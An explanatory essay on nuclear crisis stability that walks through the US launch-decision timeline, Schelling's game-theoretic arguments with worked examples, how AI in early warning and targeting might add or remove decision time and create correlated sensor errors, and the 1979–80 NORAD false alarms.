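# Nuclear crisis stability in the Cold War and with AI: decision time and the human in the loop

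## What crisis stability means and where people sit in the nuclear warning chain

For about four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed nuclear weapons at each other and went through several grave crises without either launching a nuclear attack on the other. A common explanation is that crises moved slowly enough for leaders to think again, and that the officers watching the warning screens had the time and judgement to doubt what they saw. Armed forces are now using artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up warning, analysis and targeting. Did human judgement and a slow tempo keep those crises from becoming nuclear war, and does AI take that protection away? Expert opinion is mixed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), warns that pressure for faster reactions may increase miscalculation and error. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*,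 sees a danger of new false alarms but also a chance that AI in early warning could give leaders more time.

### Stability, second strikes and launch on warning

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that waiting will be ruinous. If two states each keep all their missiles in silos whose positions the other knows, whichever fires first may destroy the other's force on the ground. Each knows that the other can work this out, so the pressure to fire can build even if neither wants a war. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, relieves this pressure, and several states seek it by hiding missiles in submarines. To retaliate, a state needs surviving weapons and, as American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* points out, enough of its command system left to direct the response.

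Strategic stability is a broader term than crisis stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean both crisis stability, where there is no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, where there is no incentive to build up a nuclear force. One can exist without the other. For example, rivals that match each other submarine for submarine are in an arms race, but each new submarine may make a first strike seem less likely to succeed.

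Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons on a report of incoming missiles, before any has exploded. The American term is "launch under attack", which Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, describes as the option to fire land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before the Russian missiles destroy their targets. This saves the silo-based missiles, but the decision depends on sensors, and the president cannot take the order back if the alarm turns out to be false. "Hair-trigger" alert is a looser, mostly critical term for keeping forces ready to fire within minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* links it to "use it or lose it" pressure on leaders.

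Leaders have feared that a first strike could target their government and its communications as well as their missiles. Strategists call an attack on the government and its communications decapitation. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Washington responded to this threat with underground command sites at Raven Rock and Mount Weather and an airborne command post.

### From a missile launch to a launch order

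Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people and systems that carry warnings up the chain of command and orders down it. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, put the American network at more than 250 components, which must satisfy an "always/never" rule. A presidential launch order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority.

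*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes, minute by minute, the American response to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume. The data go at once to warning teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America), Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) and the Pentagon. By minute four, the NORAD and Strategic Command teams must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threat is under way.

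*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines the released text of a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, perhaps since replaced, that sets out what such crews do. Crews and sensors first pick out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare (detection). They then use features such as location and bearing to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies (discrimination), and pass the result to command centres (notification). According to the instruction, staff can adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero. Commanders have chosen speed and accepted more false reports for short-range missiles fired at forces in a region, but the priority is accuracy for an attack on North America, where the instruction says there is "little room for error".

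According to Hayes, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one action, which removes a small safeguard against operator slips when a slip would do the most harm.

If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president between minutes four and nine and start an emergency conference by telephone or video. At about minute nine or ten, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences (mainly Russian civilian deaths), and recommends an option. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about ten other senior figures join if they can connect in time. According to Blair, they sometimes can't, and those who do only listen unless the president asks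 for their views.

Ground radars detect the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen. They matter because American practice calls for "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as warning from two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. Sunlight that fools an infrared sensor, for example, should not cause a false radar detection. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timings, in which the president hears of the attack, and may already have had the main briefing, before the radars can have confirmed anything. The radar check arrives while the president is choosing a response.

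The president has to make that choice by about minute seventeen and doesn't need anyone's agreement. According to a companion Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers who doubt its legality may press for changes. A military aide stays close with the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president authenticates the order by reading codes from a card called the "biscuit". Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the arrangement as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

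The Pentagon's war room then writes and transmits the order, about half the length of a tweet, by minute twenty. Missile, submarine and bomber crews check its codes against codes they hold. The land-based missile crews set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals by minute twenty-two, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes twenty-seven and thirty. In this half of the chain, people verify that the order is genuine, but nobody has the job of rechecking whether the warning was genuine. People can also introduce errors at this stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

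Decision time is the time a leader has between an assessed warning and the last moment an order can take effect. On Blair's timeline, it is therefore about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, and Lewis gives two or three at most. The estimates rest on different assumptions about how long the assessment and launch procedure take, which nobody can measure without a real attack.

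Even without AI, some weapons could leave less time for a decision than land-based missiles do. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the thirty minutes that a land-based missile needs, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Blair's timeline, the steps before the briefing and after the decision take about twenty minutes in total, so a fifteen-minute flight leaves no time to decide unless everyone moves faster than the timeline assumes. Stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines might escape detection altogether. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic missiles such as Russia's Avangard, which are fast and hard to track, to shorten the time further.

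The president has to decide within minutes only if he or she wants to fire before the warheads land. Bombers can take off early and submarines may survive, so the president can also wait. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) agree, but caution that waiting could in some circumstances leave the country worse off. When leaders aren't deciding whether to launch on warning, they may have days or weeks to deliberate, as the retired US Air Force general John Shanahan writes (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Critics of launch on warning say that a false alarm could start a war. Defenders reply that a president is unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both a fast and a slow option strengthens deterrence.

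Russia's system broadly resembles the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast Cold War networks that link hundreds of sites, aircraft and satellites under a single decision-maker. They call China's system much simpler and, because it has no Cold War hardware to refit, quicker to adopt new technology. Su and colleagues note that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure, from situation monitoring to the management of forces. China has also pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Warning crews have a less demanding job in a force that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate later than in one that may have to fire within half an hour, though Su and colleagues caution that a state could move towards launch on warning if it fears losing its ability to retaliate.

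### Automation, machine learning and language models

Computers have worked in the warning chain since the 1950s, and much of what they do counts as AI in the older sense. SIPRI (2024) distinguishes two ways of building such systems. In one, rule-based AI, developers write the rules. If a heat signature and a flight path match set criteria, the program flags a missile and passes the finding to a human operator to validate. The same input always gives the same output, so an engineer can trace a false alarm to the rule behind it. But somebody has to foresee each new situation and write a rule for it.

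In machine learning, developers run an algorithm over many examples instead of writing rules by hand. The algorithm finds statistical patterns that link inputs to the right outputs, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new cases. Deep learning does this with many-layered neural networks and is good at recognising objects in images or signals in noise. The drawback for nuclear use, according to Messmer, is that people find it hard to see how a neural network reached its answer and may not be able to reproduce it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans across many subjects, whereas an early-warning classifier does one task.

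Rocket launches happen often enough for a model to learn what one looks like, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide much training data. Su and colleagues observe that developers are turning to language models because of this scarcity, though many specialists doubt these models would be reliable in a crisis.

The table places six possible entry points on Blair's timeline. The two right-hand columns draw mainly on Saltini and colleagues. The last column describes possible uses, and governments have confirmed few of them.

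| Point on the chain | Minutes after launch | Older automation | What learning systems could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | 1 to 4 | Alerts when heat or flight path passes a preset threshold | Pattern recognition that separates launches from normal activity |
| Data fusion | 1 to 15 | Matching of satellite detections with radar tracks | Faster merging of many more kinds of data |
| Threat assessment | 4 to 15 | Calculation of trajectory, impact point and time to impact | Telling warheads from decoys; spotting changes in an adversary's behaviour |
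| Option drafting | 9 to 17 | Display of prepared options and their consequences | New courses of action, with a recommendation, within moments |
| Targeting | Before the crisis and up to 22 | Fixed flight profiles and prepared strike plans | Target lists that change as intelligence comes in |
| Communications security | Throughout | Pre-programmed composition of launch messages | Rerouting of messages around damage, jamming or interception |

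Data fusion is the most advanced of the publicly known applications. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data were previously in separate systems, and combining them lets operators assess threats faster.

Where this kind of speed occurs in the warning chain determines whether it gives the president more time. If a learning system let the warning teams report high confidence at minute two instead of minute four, the president could gain two minutes. But the radars still couldn't detect the missiles until they climbed above the radar horizon, so the added minutes would come before the second, independent check, when the only evidence was from satellites. Distinguishing real attacks from false alarms more accurately,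 at the same speed, might help more than the extra two minutes.

Analysts disagree about how far newer AI has already entered nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. Their evidence is Strategic Command's stated plans, which are weaker evidence than a fielded system would be, and work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which do not run the warning chain. Shanahan worries more about an indirect route, in which an analyst outside the nuclear system uses a language model to summarise intelligence and the summary goes into a wider assessment. That assessment then reaches the president's advisers with no indication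 that a model contributed to it.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until a person approves it. An American missile leaves its silo only after the president has given an order and a crew has acted on it. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself and the person can only stop it, as with an air-defence battery that fires at incoming rockets automatically while an operator watches. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine acts by itself and no one can stop it, as with a sea mine that explodes under a passing ship.

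Su and colleagues found that states promising human control over nuclear weapons have not agreed on which of these they mean. Nor have they agreed on which actions the promise covers. The Congressional Research Service quotes the official American commitment of 2022, which keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the work of the warning crews. A promise about the launch decision alone would allow software to do everything up to minute ten, as long as a person then approved the launch.

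Most military AI used near that decision would be decision support, meaning software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options, and leaves the choice to a person. A program that shows the president three possible responses with estimated deaths for each is decision support, even if it ranks one of them first.

People can misuse such advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a warning officer might report a satellite alert up the chain because the screen reads "high confidence", even though radars that should by then have detected the missiles show nothing. Shanahan expects stress and time pressure to make this bias worse. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as when an officer who sat through a false alarm last month dismisses a real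 one. The two errors can be hard for an officer to tell apart during an alert. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite alert false in September 1983, was right to doubt it, but the same doubt would have been algorithm aversion if the missiles had been real.

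## What theory says about time, error and the urge to strike first

The more a country would lose by waiting if the missiles were real, the harder it is for a president to hold back because an alarm might be false. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the late 1950s, partly for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could still reason their way into war. He later made the paper a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

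### Schelling's burglar and his warning system

In Schelling's opening example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave without a fight. But each may shoot because he expects the other to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. It seems that even a slight temptation to fire first would grow with each round of this guessing until someone fired.

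Schelling tested this with a game and found that it doesn't happen between players who simply calculate. Each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once and −0.5 if it suffers a surprise attack. He then gave each side a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through madness, a mistake or a motive its rival has misjudged. If that chance is 20% on each side, planning to wait scores 0.64 on average and planning to attack scores 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80% for one side and 20% for the other, the side with the 20% chance does better to attack (0.1 against −0.14 for waiting). The other side can foresee that, so it attacks too. With these payoffs the threshold is 50%. While both sides' chances are below it, their fear of each other's fear adds nothing to the basic risk, but if either side's chance is above it,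 both attack.

If fright makes each of two armed men more likely to shoot, and each can see the other's fright, the danger rises round by round. Schelling found that the same thing could happen between rational governments if their warning systems made mistakes. A warning crew can mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and start a war. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, a crew that demands less evidence will miss fewer bombers and react to more seagulls. A government that grows more afraid of attack will usually tell its crews to demand less evidence. It is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to demand less evidence too. The risk may settle at a higher level or keep rising.

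Both governments would be safer if both demanded more evidence before attacking. Schelling saw that they would have trouble verifying an agreement to do so, because the standard lies largely in instructions about how sure to be and how long to wait, which an inspector can't see by looking at a radar. He also warned that better equipment could lead to more mistaken attacks. Even if a new system gives fewer false alarms at any given sensitivity, its owner may respond by making it more sensitive.

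Schelling's remedy was to make waiting safe. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that an accident leads to war only if people decide to start one, which they may do if they believe that whoever strikes first gains a great deal. Without that advantage, a leader who sees a doubtful alarm can wait for better evidence, and the rival, knowing this, has less reason to hurry. Bombers on airborne patrol may have more accidents than bombers on the ground and still make accidental war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely in the air doesn't need to react at once. By contrast, a force that is good only for striking first doesn't deter a frightened enemy and may convince him that waiting is too dangerous.

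### An illustrative game

The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much survivable forces could matter. It gives one side's payoffs, first when each side's weapons are easy to destroy on the ground and then when most would survive an attack.

| Outcome | Vulnerable forces | Survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| This side strikes, the other waits | −20 | −80 |
| The other strikes, this side waits | −100 | −100 |
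| Both strike | −60 | −90 |
| Waiting is better while the chance of attack is below | 1/3 | about 0.89 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side is attacking, then with vulnerable forces, waiting is worth −100*p* on average and striking is worth −60*p* − 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one third. Schelling's general rule is to wait as long as *p*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. In the first column, the loss from wrongly attacking is 20 (the difference between 0 and −20) and the loss from wrongly waiting is 40 (the difference between −60 and −100). The ratio is one half, which again gives a threshold of one third. In the second column, the losses are 80 and 10, so the ratio is 8 and the threshold is eight ninths.

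A leader who launches on warning ends up in the "both strike" row if the alarm is real and strikes first if it is false. Being struck while waiting is equally terrible in both columns. But with survivable forces, firing at once saves little if the alarm is real and brings ruinous retaliation if it is false. This is why Schelling thought the number of weapons was a poor measure of strength. In his example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival.

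Setting "both wait" at zero assumes that the crisis ends peacefully if nobody fires. A leader who thinks war is coming anyway would put a lower value on waiting. If that value falls from 0 to −15 with vulnerable forces, a wrong attack is only 5 points worse than waiting, and the threshold drops to one in nine. AI could have this effect without being connected to nuclear weapons. A RAND researcher quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) feared that AI might make people expect to lose if they hesitated, and so give them "itchier trigger fingers".

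### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

The other half of the problem is estimating *p*. Suppose that a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 periods without an attack (a period might be an hour or a day). Suppose also that in a bad crisis the chance of an attack in any one period is one in 1,000. In a million such periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them. It would also give about 999 false alarms, so only about half of its alarms would be real.

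If a second, entirely independent sensor with the same error rates also sounds, the estimate rises to 99.9%, because the second sensor would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about one of the 999 false ones. If the second sensor should have seen the attack by now and shows nothing, the estimate falls to about 1%.

In peacetime, if the chance of an attack is one in 10 million, nearly every alarm from the same equipment is false.

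| What the sensors show | Crisis (1 in 1,000) | Peacetime (1 in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | about 50% | about 0.01% |
| Two independent alarms | about 99.9% | about 9% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | about 1% | about 0.0001% |
| Second alarm that repeats the first sensor's data | about 50% | about 0.01% |

A leader who applied these figures to the game would ignore even two independent alarms in peacetime, because 9% is below both thresholds. In the crisis, a leader with vulnerable forces would fire after one alarm, while a leader with survivable forces would wait for the second sensor. The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, and that estimate has to come from diplomacy, intelligence and some sense of what the other government wants. Real estimates would be far vaguer than one in 1,000, because no country has ever suffered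 a nuclear missile attack and so there is no past rate to use.

### When software combines the sensors

The last row of the table bears directly on AI. If the second alarm only repeats the first sensor's data, it would have sounded whether the attack was real or not, so the leader learns nothing from it. Partial overlap also makes the second alarm weaker evidence. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, such as a fault in a shared computer. After two alarms, the probability that the attack is real is then about 91% in a crisis, down from 99.9% with independent sensors, and about 0.1% in peacetime, down from 9%.

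An AI system that fuses all the sensors into one assessment could create overlap of this kind, because one corrupted input or one flaw in the model can affect the whole result. Lin (2025), a security researcher at Stanford University, gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* from November 1979, when a training tape got into an American warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so somebody had to look outside the data to find the error. Lin concludes that an AI system built to integrate those data would almost certainly have reported an attack.

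Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether the United States should extend its two-sensor rule to AI by requiring two independent systems with different algorithms and training data. This would help if one model had a blind spot or an enemy had learned to fool it. The two models would also need separate sensors and separate lines to the people who compare their answers, because the safeguard would not have helped in 1979 if both had read the same tape.

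Training could introduce another error. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, with so few real data, developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks. If half of the simulated cases were attacks and nobody corrected for this, a model with the error rates above would report 99.9% confidence in an attack after one alarm. The correct figure in peacetime is 0.01%. An officer who saw only the number on the screen could not tell that it assumed an attack was as likely as not before the alarm.

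The wording of an algorithm's output can also mislead. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees "fueling" on the screen may look for more information, whereas the label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about intent that may be wrong.

More accurate software would help with much of this, but it could also produce the result Schelling warned about. Suppose AI cuts the first sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one in 10,000 periods. In the crisis, a single alarm would then raise the estimated probability of attack to 91%, just above the launch threshold for survivable forces. A leader who fired as soon as the estimate passed the threshold would previously have needed alarms from both sensors. Without an attack, both would sound in only one period in a million. Now the first sensor's alarm would be enough, and it sounds falsely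 in one period in 10,000. The better sensor would therefore make a mistaken launch 100 times more likely. A leader can avoid this by still waiting for the second sensor, but that takes time.

### The time budget

Decision time is what remains after a subtraction:

*decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − execution*

On Blair's timeline, that is 27 − 1 − 9 − 10, which leaves the president about seven minutes.

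Faster assessment leaves more time to decide. Horowitz, a political scientist who held a senior post at the Pentagon until 2024, argues that quicker recognition of a launch could "buy back time" and allow slower, more deliberate thought. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, makes a similar case in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, arguing that a few minutes matter a lot to a president who must choose between firing at once and riding out the attack. If software cut the assessment from nine minutes to six, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven.

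The value of the extra minutes depends on what the president can learn in them. Faster assessment adds time before the radar check, when the estimate in the crisis example is still 50%. Faster execution lets the president decide later. If the order and launch took seven minutes instead of ten, the president could wait until minute twenty to decide, and the radars should have moved the estimate to 99.9% or 1% by minute fifteen. Saving three minutes on execution would therefore be more useful, although a faster launch procedure would also leave crews less time to question an unusual order.

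The president may not get the time that faster assessment saves. A rival could cancel a three-minute gain by moving its missiles close enough to take three minutes off their flight, and staff may fill the time with more options and longer briefings. For some states, faster software could make launch on warning possible for the first time. If missiles arrive in fifteen minutes and the steps other than the decision take twenty, the state can't launch before they hit and has to plan on absorbing the attack. Software that cut those steps to twelve minutes would give its leader three minutes to decide, but it would also make the state more likely to fire on a false alarm.

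A fast conventional war could also leave less time for nuclear decisions. Horowitz describes the fear that armies with AI will fight so fast that a government could lose before it has made a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. A government with this fear might adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. He also presents the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume a rapid defeat on the battlefield, so a faster one may not change them much.

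### Do hypersonic weapons cut decision time to single digits?

Peter W. Singer, who writes on defence technology, thinks new weapons threaten decision time more than AI in the command system does. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, he says that command systems traditionally allowed roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a strike and weigh a response, and that a hypersonic weapon cuts this to under ten. He means boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard, which launch on a rocket and then glide and steer through the upper atmosphere.

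The comparison is misleading because the 15 to 30 minutes include the time for checking the warning. Even with an ordinary missile, the president has less than ten of those minutes to decide. Gliders don't shorten the flight much either, because, as Singer himself notes, they are not substantially faster than intercontinental ballistic missiles.

The first warning should also come as early as before, because a glider needs a large rocket to get up to speed and infrared satellites can see the plume. Tracking the glider after that is harder. Air friction heats it, but it is still much fainter than a burning rocket, and how long a satellite can follow it depends on the sensor. Because the glider can turn, its early path is also a poor guide to where it will land.

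Ground radars lose far more warning time against gliders, because the earth's curve hides low objects. A radar can detect an intercontinental missile near the top of its arc, 1,200 kilometres up, from about 4,000 kilometres away, but a glider 50 kilometres up from only about 800 kilometres away. At six kilometres a second, the glider covers that distance in a little over two minutes, whereas the ballistic missile is in view for roughly ten. Radars placed well forward of the targets would add some minutes in both cases.

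The president would therefore have about as long to decide as before, but with less evidence. The radars could not confirm a glider attack by minute seventeen. A lack of radar detections by then would no longer suggest a false alarm, because the radars would also detect nothing in a real attack. In the crisis example, the estimate would stay at 50%, which is above the threshold for vulnerable forces.

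Singer's claim is if anything too mild for a state that relies on radar and has no launch-detection satellites, because that state might get only two or three minutes of warning. Weapons based close to their targets also leave less time, but a ballistic missile fired from the same place would arrive about as soon. Singer wants governments to prioritize limits on hypersonic weapons. Losing a second, independent check is a better reason to do so than losing minutes.

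### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also change the payoffs in the game. Submarines and mobile missile launchers move a country from the first column of the table to the second because an enemy can't find them. Shanahan considers it especially destabilising for states to use AI to track each other's nuclear forces continuously, because a country that doubts its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first. With payoffs halfway between the two columns (−50 for striking first, −100 for being struck while waiting and −75 for both striking), the threshold falls from 0.89 to two thirds. If every submarine and launcher could be found, it would return to one third. In Schelling's game, only one side has to cross its threshold for both to strike, because the other side can foresee the attack.

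Horowitz describes how such tracking might work. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence almost immediately. At sea, sensors placed in advance at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report passing submarines. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to build ocean data sets and train algorithms that outperform people at tracking.

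Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a disarming strike. An attacker has to know where all the launchers are at the same moment, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrives. Underwater drones are small, short of power and barely able to communicate, and monitoring even a few narrow passages would take a very large number of sensors. The attacker also has to be almost perfect. If it had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 40 launchers, it would have less than a 2% chance of destroying them all, and on average four would survive to retaliate.

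There are two good answers to this. The chances may not be independent, since one new method of detection might expose a whole fleet at once. The attacker could also fire from nearby. In *Nukes and AI*, Vaddi describes conventional weapons that loiter near mobile launchers and strike soon after an order. He sees a benefit, because a country that can destroy launchers this way needs fewer nuclear warheads and might accept deeper arms reductions. But the owner of the launchers would see these weapons as preparation for a first strike.

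A government's beliefs about the technology may matter more than the technology itself. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are visible has the same reason to hurry as one whose submarines really are. Singer argues that such mistakes are especially likely with AI, because a rival can count ships and missiles but can't observe how well a model will perform in war. He compares the present to the years before 1914, when many leaders believed, until trench warfare showed otherwise, that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker.

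Lin expects states to fail to agree on limits to AI that helps a first strike, because compliance would be hard to check. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs.

### Will AI make crises more stable?

Few writers in this debate think AI is simply good or bad for stability. Depp and Scharre, who are among the more hopeful, think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, provided that people examine the evidence and don't just approve the machine's output. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, goes further in *Nukes and AI*. He wants AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

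Shanahan has the best reply to this. He accepts that AI could make warning more reliable and help verify arms control agreements. But he expects errors to spread from one model to another across connected systems, many of them outside nuclear command, and he fears leaders will have false confidence in the result. A carefully designed warning system could still be misled by a mistake in an intelligence report. Even a rumour that a state was reducing human oversight could alarm its rivals. On balance, he thinks the dangers of much faster decisions, or of fewer people in the launch process, are likely to outweigh the benefits. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees about launch decisions but still wants American forces to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate.

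Horowitz disagrees with Shanahan, arguing that many of the frightening scenarios require armed forces to act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work and don't like to give up control of them. Tired or badly trained people also make deadly mistakes, so keeping AI out is risky too. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointment, and finally, with experience, as much as its performance justifies. The early period of too much trust is the most dangerous for warning systems, but when people trust too little, crews might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.

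In Horowitz's account, a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends mostly on how sure it is that it can retaliate. A confident state has little reason to take such risks, while North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting. This fits Schelling's argument well, but AI could destroy that confidence by making submarines and launchers easier to find. Caution among secure states also does not restrain insecure ones. Horowitz admits that hardly any evidence exists yet on how nuclear forces will use AI. The Pentagon seems to be in no hurry. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" there to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on cybersecurity for NC3 continues.

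Lin thinks it makes little sense to judge AI apart from the forces it supports. If a country gave up its silo-based missiles, it would have no need to launch them on warning, and an error by a warning algorithm would matter much less. Even without silos, though, leaders would still fear a decapitation strike. Lin also considers dangers from AI outside nuclear command, such as a system with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also supported the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might see the attack as the start of a nuclear one.

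Singer is surely right that no leader is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine. Politicians usually trust their own judgement, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But Lin points out that nobody has seriously proposed giving a machine that decision, so Singer's main argument is against a view that few specialists hold. The argument also barely applies to the officers and analysts who prepare what the president sees. A president who would never ask a machine whether to launch might still act on a briefing that includes the figure "99.9%", without knowing that software produced it from a single sensor.

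## Cold War false alarms and who caught them

In 1979 and 1980, American warning officers could check one display against another. The warning satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed data straight to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's war room and a reserve post in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its analysis of data from all the sensors. In the best-known American false alarms, the displays that depended on NORAD's computers showed a mass attack while the direct feeds showed nothing.

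Harmless signals were part of the daily work. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 3,703 routine conferences among the posts in the eighteen months to June 1980. Another 147 dealt with detections of possible threats to North America. If NORAD's commander thought an attack was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There were four of these in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference, which would have included the president, had never taken place.

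Two of the four alarms began with real objects. In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands during troop training, and one flight path seemed to point towards the United States. In October 1979, a West Coast radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), one of three radars had indicated "with high confidence" a missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to start a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but the officers only considered it. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that seemed to remain (National Security Archive,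 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Simulated data from a test had got into the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a top-secret memo, which Odom passed to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once from their display that the attack was false, but they began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct feeds did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles.

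The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but this contradicts both other accounts and is probably a mistake.

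By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without the president aboard. Several popular accounts describe a larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. But Brown told Carter in a secret report that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Brown had reason to defend his department, but his report is still better evidence than later retellings.

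According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. NORAD could never reproduce the failure. The familiar story that someone loaded the wrong training tape is therefore also too simple.

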